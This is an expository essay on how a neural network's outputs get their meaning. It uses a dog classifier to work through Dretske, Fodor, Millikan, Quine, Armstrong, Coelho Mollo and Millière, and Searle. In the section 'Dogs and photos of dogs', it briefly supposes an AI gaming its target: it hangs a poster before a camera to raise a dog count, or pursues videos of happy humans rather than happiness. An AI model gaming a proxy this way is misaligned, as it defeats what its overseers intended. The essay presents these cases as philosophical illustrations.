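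On Dretske's account, what a network's "dog" output means depends on how the network was trained. Two networks could end up with identical weights even if one trained on photos of dogs and cats and the other on a collection in which people had also labelled foxes at dusk "dog". They would give the same output for every image, but calling a fox at dusk "dog" would be an error for the first network and correct for the second.

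Fodor's two main objections were that there is no principled moment at which learning stops and use begins, and that the theory ignores what would have happened if the learner had met other things. The first is weak against a classifier whose weights no longer change after training, but the second applies fully. If a photo of a fox at dusk had appeared near the end of training, the network would have output "dog" for it too, and it was only by chance that none appeared.

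A person would probably have labelled the fox "non-dog" and corrected the network through further training. But if that correction is what makes the network's "dog" output about dogs, the output's meaning depends on the labeller's concept of a dog instead of on the network's training photos.

Christiansen and Chater object that a finite training set never determines one concept, even with perfect feedback. For instance, a learner's examples of people fit both "person" and "person or pattern of shadows", much as Goodman's emeralds fit both "green" and "grue". They say that how the learner responds to new cases determines which concept it has formed. But then a later error shows that the learner had formed a different concept, which again rules out having the right concept and occasionally misapplying it.

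### Which link depends on which

Fodor's own solution, which he published in 1987 and refined in 1990, is asymmetric dependence. Foxes trigger "dog" only because dogs do, and not the other way round. If dogs stopped triggering the output, foxes would stop too, but if the observer learned to recognise foxes, dogs would still trigger it. On this account, the output therefore means "dog", and no learning period or list of good conditions is needed.

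A developer can try something like Fodor's test on a network. Further training with foxes labelled "non-dog" may break the link between foxes and the "dog" output while leaving the link between dogs and that output intact. But the developer could also label dogs "non-dog" and foxes at dusk "dog", and train until only the foxes trigger the output. The fox link would then survive without the dog link. Fodor needs a reason to ignore this second change. He can't just say that it alters what the output means, because the test is supposed to determine what the output means.

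The test gives a plausible result for shortcuts. If a network responds only to grass, dogs trigger its "dog" output only through the grass around them, so the output means "grass" despite its label. But dogs trigger any image classifier's output only through pixels, so by the same reasoning, perhaps every such output means a pattern of pixels.

The encyclopedia describes this problem for human vision, where the rival meaning is "retinal projection of a dog". Fodor replied that dogs produce an open-ended variety of sensory patterns, so the link to dogs does not depend on any fixed set of them. This reply helps less with a trained classifier that accepts images of one size, because its weights determine exactly which images it labels "dog", and that set is finite, though enormous.

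### What the output is for

The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains meaning in terms of function, and a thing can have a function it fails to perform. A damaged heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping blood, because pumping is what led past hearts to survive. In Millikan's best-known example, a beaver slaps the water with its tail to warn others. The slap means danger even if most slaps are false alarms, because diving for cover at the sound helped beavers only when there was danger.

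This account doesn't rely on what usually happens, so an output could mean "dog" even where foxes trigger it more often than dogs do. The lecture notes *Some Thoughts on Millikan's "Biosemantics"* explain that statistically normal conditions could not fix a meaning, because a red face can normally come from sunburn, exertion or embarrassment.

A classifier could get its function from its designers, who wanted something that detects dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) argues that such functions can't explain where meaning originally comes from, because they depend on intentions, which already have meaning.

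Training might give a network a function without relying on the designers' intentions. Gradient descent keeps changes to the weights that lower the loss, which resembles natural selection in some ways, and several philosophers accept that learning can create functions. But the selection used only the training photos, so if none of them showed a fox, responding to dogs would have lowered the loss as much as responding to either dogs or foxes at dusk. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* calls this kind of indeterminacy the main objection to function theories.

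Teleosemantic theories are also controversial because they make the content of an organism's present thoughts depend on its history (Godfrey-Smith 1998, *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*). The two identical networks would again differ in meaning. Defenders accept this consequence, and the theories can explain error better than a simple causal theory can.

None of these proposals is generally accepted. According to the encyclopedia's entry on causal theories, attempts to separate the causes that fix meaning from all the others repeatedly risk presupposing meaning.

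### Gavagai and the thermostat

W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing cannot show which meaning is right, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts and its present stage. Quine concluded that a speaker's behaviour does not determine what the word refers to.

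Armstrong replies that grounding is an empirical matter. In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, he proposes that an internal variable *X* is a symbol for an external variable *x*, within a set of environments, if knowing *X* lets one predict *x* well there. One measure of how well *X* predicts *x* is their mutual information, the same quantity that the DivDis method minimises between its two heads. If *x* is a yes-or-no variable with both values equally likely, mutual information ranges from 0 bits, when *X* gives no information about *x*, to 1 bit, when knowing *X* is enough to know *x* for certain.

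Suppose half the images show dogs, half show grass, and the classifier outputs "dog" for half of all the images. The rates of agreement in the table are made up, with errors split equally between the two outputs.

| Environment | Agreement with "dog" | Information about dogs | Agreement with "grass" | Information about grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| source, complete correlation | 100% | 1 bit | 100% | 1 bit |
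| dogs and grass occur independently | 90% | 0.53 bits | 60% | 0.03 bits |

The output is an equally good symbol for dogs and grass in the source environment, but in the second environment it is a fairly good symbol for dogs and almost useless for grass. Armstrong's own example is a network trained on black cats and white dogs. He says that within that collection "cat" and "black" are synonyms, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two the network has learned. The question becomes meaningful once the images include a white cat.

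A thermostat shows why the set of environments matters. In a laboratory, its internal variable follows both the temperature and the current in the wire from the thermometer. If someone leaves the thermometer in the sun, the variable still follows the current but not the room's temperature. Armstrong concludes that the thermostat is better described as measuring current.

Armstrong applies the same standard to Quine's puzzle, treating "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" as synonyms if no situation that a speaker could ordinarily meet distinguishes them. Evidence from inside the speaker might still distinguish them, for instance if a variable for "part of an animal" became active along with the word "rabbit".

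But prediction alone does not solve the disjunction problem. In the collection with 20 foxes at dusk, the output predicts "dog or fox at dusk" perfectly and "dog" slightly less well. Armstrong can accept this because he asks how well a particular symbol is grounded for a particular concept. A person supplies the concept, and the measurements show how closely the output follows it. Developers can use the answer, though Fodor was asking a slightly different question.

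A commenter on Armstrong's essay objects that treating variables as the basic unit assumes that symbols are already connected to their meanings. People understand a cup by using it before they have a word for it, and the word attaches to that practical knowledge. A dog classifier has no such knowledge for its label to attach to.

### Dogs and photos of dogs

Every training example for a dog classifier is a photo, so the labels fit "dog" and "photo of a dog" equally well. Armstrong raises the same ambiguity with an AI trained on videos of happy humans. The AI might learn to aim for more happy humans or for more videos of happy humans, and the training videos fit both goals equally well.

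A program that only sorts photos gives the same answers whether its "dog" output refers to dogs or to images that look like dogs. The difference matters when something acts on the output. If a shelter's camera counts dogs and another program tries to raise the count, that program could bring in more dogs or hang a poster of dogs in front of the lens. Labelling photos of such posters "non-dog" would help, but the labelled examples would still all be images, and a good enough fake would produce the same pixels as a real dog.

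A photo's history can determine what it is a photo of when its pixels don't. The philosopher Dennis Stampe considered a photo of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. It resembles both equally, but it is a photo of Judy because she played the right part in causing it. A photo of a dog is likewise connected to a particular animal, but the network receives only the pixels and has no other information about where they came from.

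Armstrong suggests that a system could keep both goals, with diminishing returns for each, so it would pursue some real happiness and some videos. He adds that defining "happy" would take far more than these two readings. One commenter points out that with exponentially many possible goals, the intended one might get almost no weight, and another replies that many variants of the intended goal would also produce happiness. A third suggests giving the system a bias towards treating images as evidence of hidden causes. For dogs, the system would then prefer "an animal produced this picture" to "this picture has certain pixels", a preference that the labels do not supply.

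Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also rely on causal history. They ask how vectors, the lists of numbers inside a language model, could refer to things in the world when the model has trained only on text. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and argue that the central one is referential grounding, which connects a representation to what it refers to. In their view, some language models already have the right causal and historical relations to the world, especially those that developers have adjusted using people's ratings of their answers. They also argue that neither a body nor several kinds of input, such as text and images, is necessary or sufficient for referential grounding.

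If they are right, a camera alone does not determine whether a classifier refers to dogs. Labels from people who recognise dogs may matter more, because they give training a standard of correctness. But if every dog in the training photos appeared with grass, then grass is part of the same causal history, and something about that history must still determine whether the output is about dogs or grass.

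Coelho Mollo and Millière leave open whether language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) questions whether referential grounding deserves priority and asks what successful reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding.

### Do networks have concepts?

Whether a network's "dog" output is about dogs depends partly on what it takes to have a concept. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, sets a modest standard that animals can meet. Having concepts requires being able to combine them in different ways and to use them when the things they represent are absent. In an example from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, a dog that can treat the same neighbour as a hunting partner at one time and a threat at another seems to have separate concepts that it can recombine. Another account that Boge uses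 requires a small set of contrasting concepts. Having the concept "red", for example, requires having a concept of some other colour and concepts of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square.

A classifier with a single output for "dog" does poorly by this standard, because it responds only to the current image and has nothing to combine the output with. CLIP comes closer to recombination, because it has to match captions such as "dog on sand" and "goat on grass" to the right images. Boge argues that networks have "functional concept proxies" instead of concepts. These are internal structures that give a network some of the abilities that concepts give people, but fail in ways that reveal the difference. Boge is cautious partly because we lack evidence that present networks are conscious, and readers who think concepts don't require consciousness will find that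 reason less persuasive.

Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, starts from a weaker standard that treats having a concept as a matter of abilities. Räz distinguishes the set of things that fall under a concept from its meaning, which includes relations such as a cat being an animal and usually having fur. Training labels give a network only part of the set. Even so, there is evidence that networks learn relations between concepts that nobody labelled. For example, one network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars appeared to develop a detector for aeroplanes.

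Identifying such a detector raises Quine's problem again. People look at the image regions that activate it most and see planes, but Räz notes that the network may be responding to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars". In another method, the user supplies examples of a concept, such as fur, and random counterexamples. The method then finds the direction in a layer's activity that best separates the two sets and measures how strongly that direction affects an output. If all the example photos of fur also show grass, the direction may represent grass. Räz suggests combining several methods and using artificial images, which would let researchers vary one feature at a time.

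Freeborn treats understanding as a matter of degree. A system understands some property of its target if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, has a stable connection to the target and supports reliable predictions. Pure memorisation does not qualify. Freeborn argues that deep networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "fractured" into pieces that each work only in some conditions. This description fits a classifier that recognises dogs by their appearance in most settings and relies on the background in others. It also avoids a yes-or-no verdict on whether such a classifier has the concept.

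### Meaning on loan

A simpler view is that a classifier's output means only what people use it to mean. The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that the symbols in a computer are like the words in a book, whose meaning comes from readers. Philosophers call this derived meaning. A percent sign or a red octagon has a meaning only because people have agreed on one, whereas people's thoughts seem to have meaning without such agreement.

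There are good reasons to hold this view. The textbook's network would have learned just as well if the programmer had used 1 for cats and 0 for dogs, and the word "dog" appears nowhere in its weights. The view also explains why the output means "dog" and not "dog or fox at dusk": the people who built and use the classifier want to find dogs.

Harnad replies that a system could be connected to things without depending on an interpreter. A robot that dealt with the world as fully as people do would pick out cats whether or not anyone read its symbols as referring to cats. A dog classifier is far from such a robot, but part of the reply applies to it, because its weights determine which images trigger its output, however people interpret that output. People can decide that the output should track dogs, but calling it "dog" does not stop it from responding to grass.

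Mistakes show the difference between the classifier and Harnad's robot most clearly. Harnad imagines a forager who lives on mushrooms and has to tell them from slightly poisonous toadstools. Eating a toadstool makes the forager sick, and avoiding a good mushroom leaves the forager hungry, so the forager can be wrong even if nobody else is there to judge. Nothing like this happens to a classifier that labels a fox "dog". Its only feedback was a loss calculated from people's labels, so people still set the standard that makes the label a mistake.
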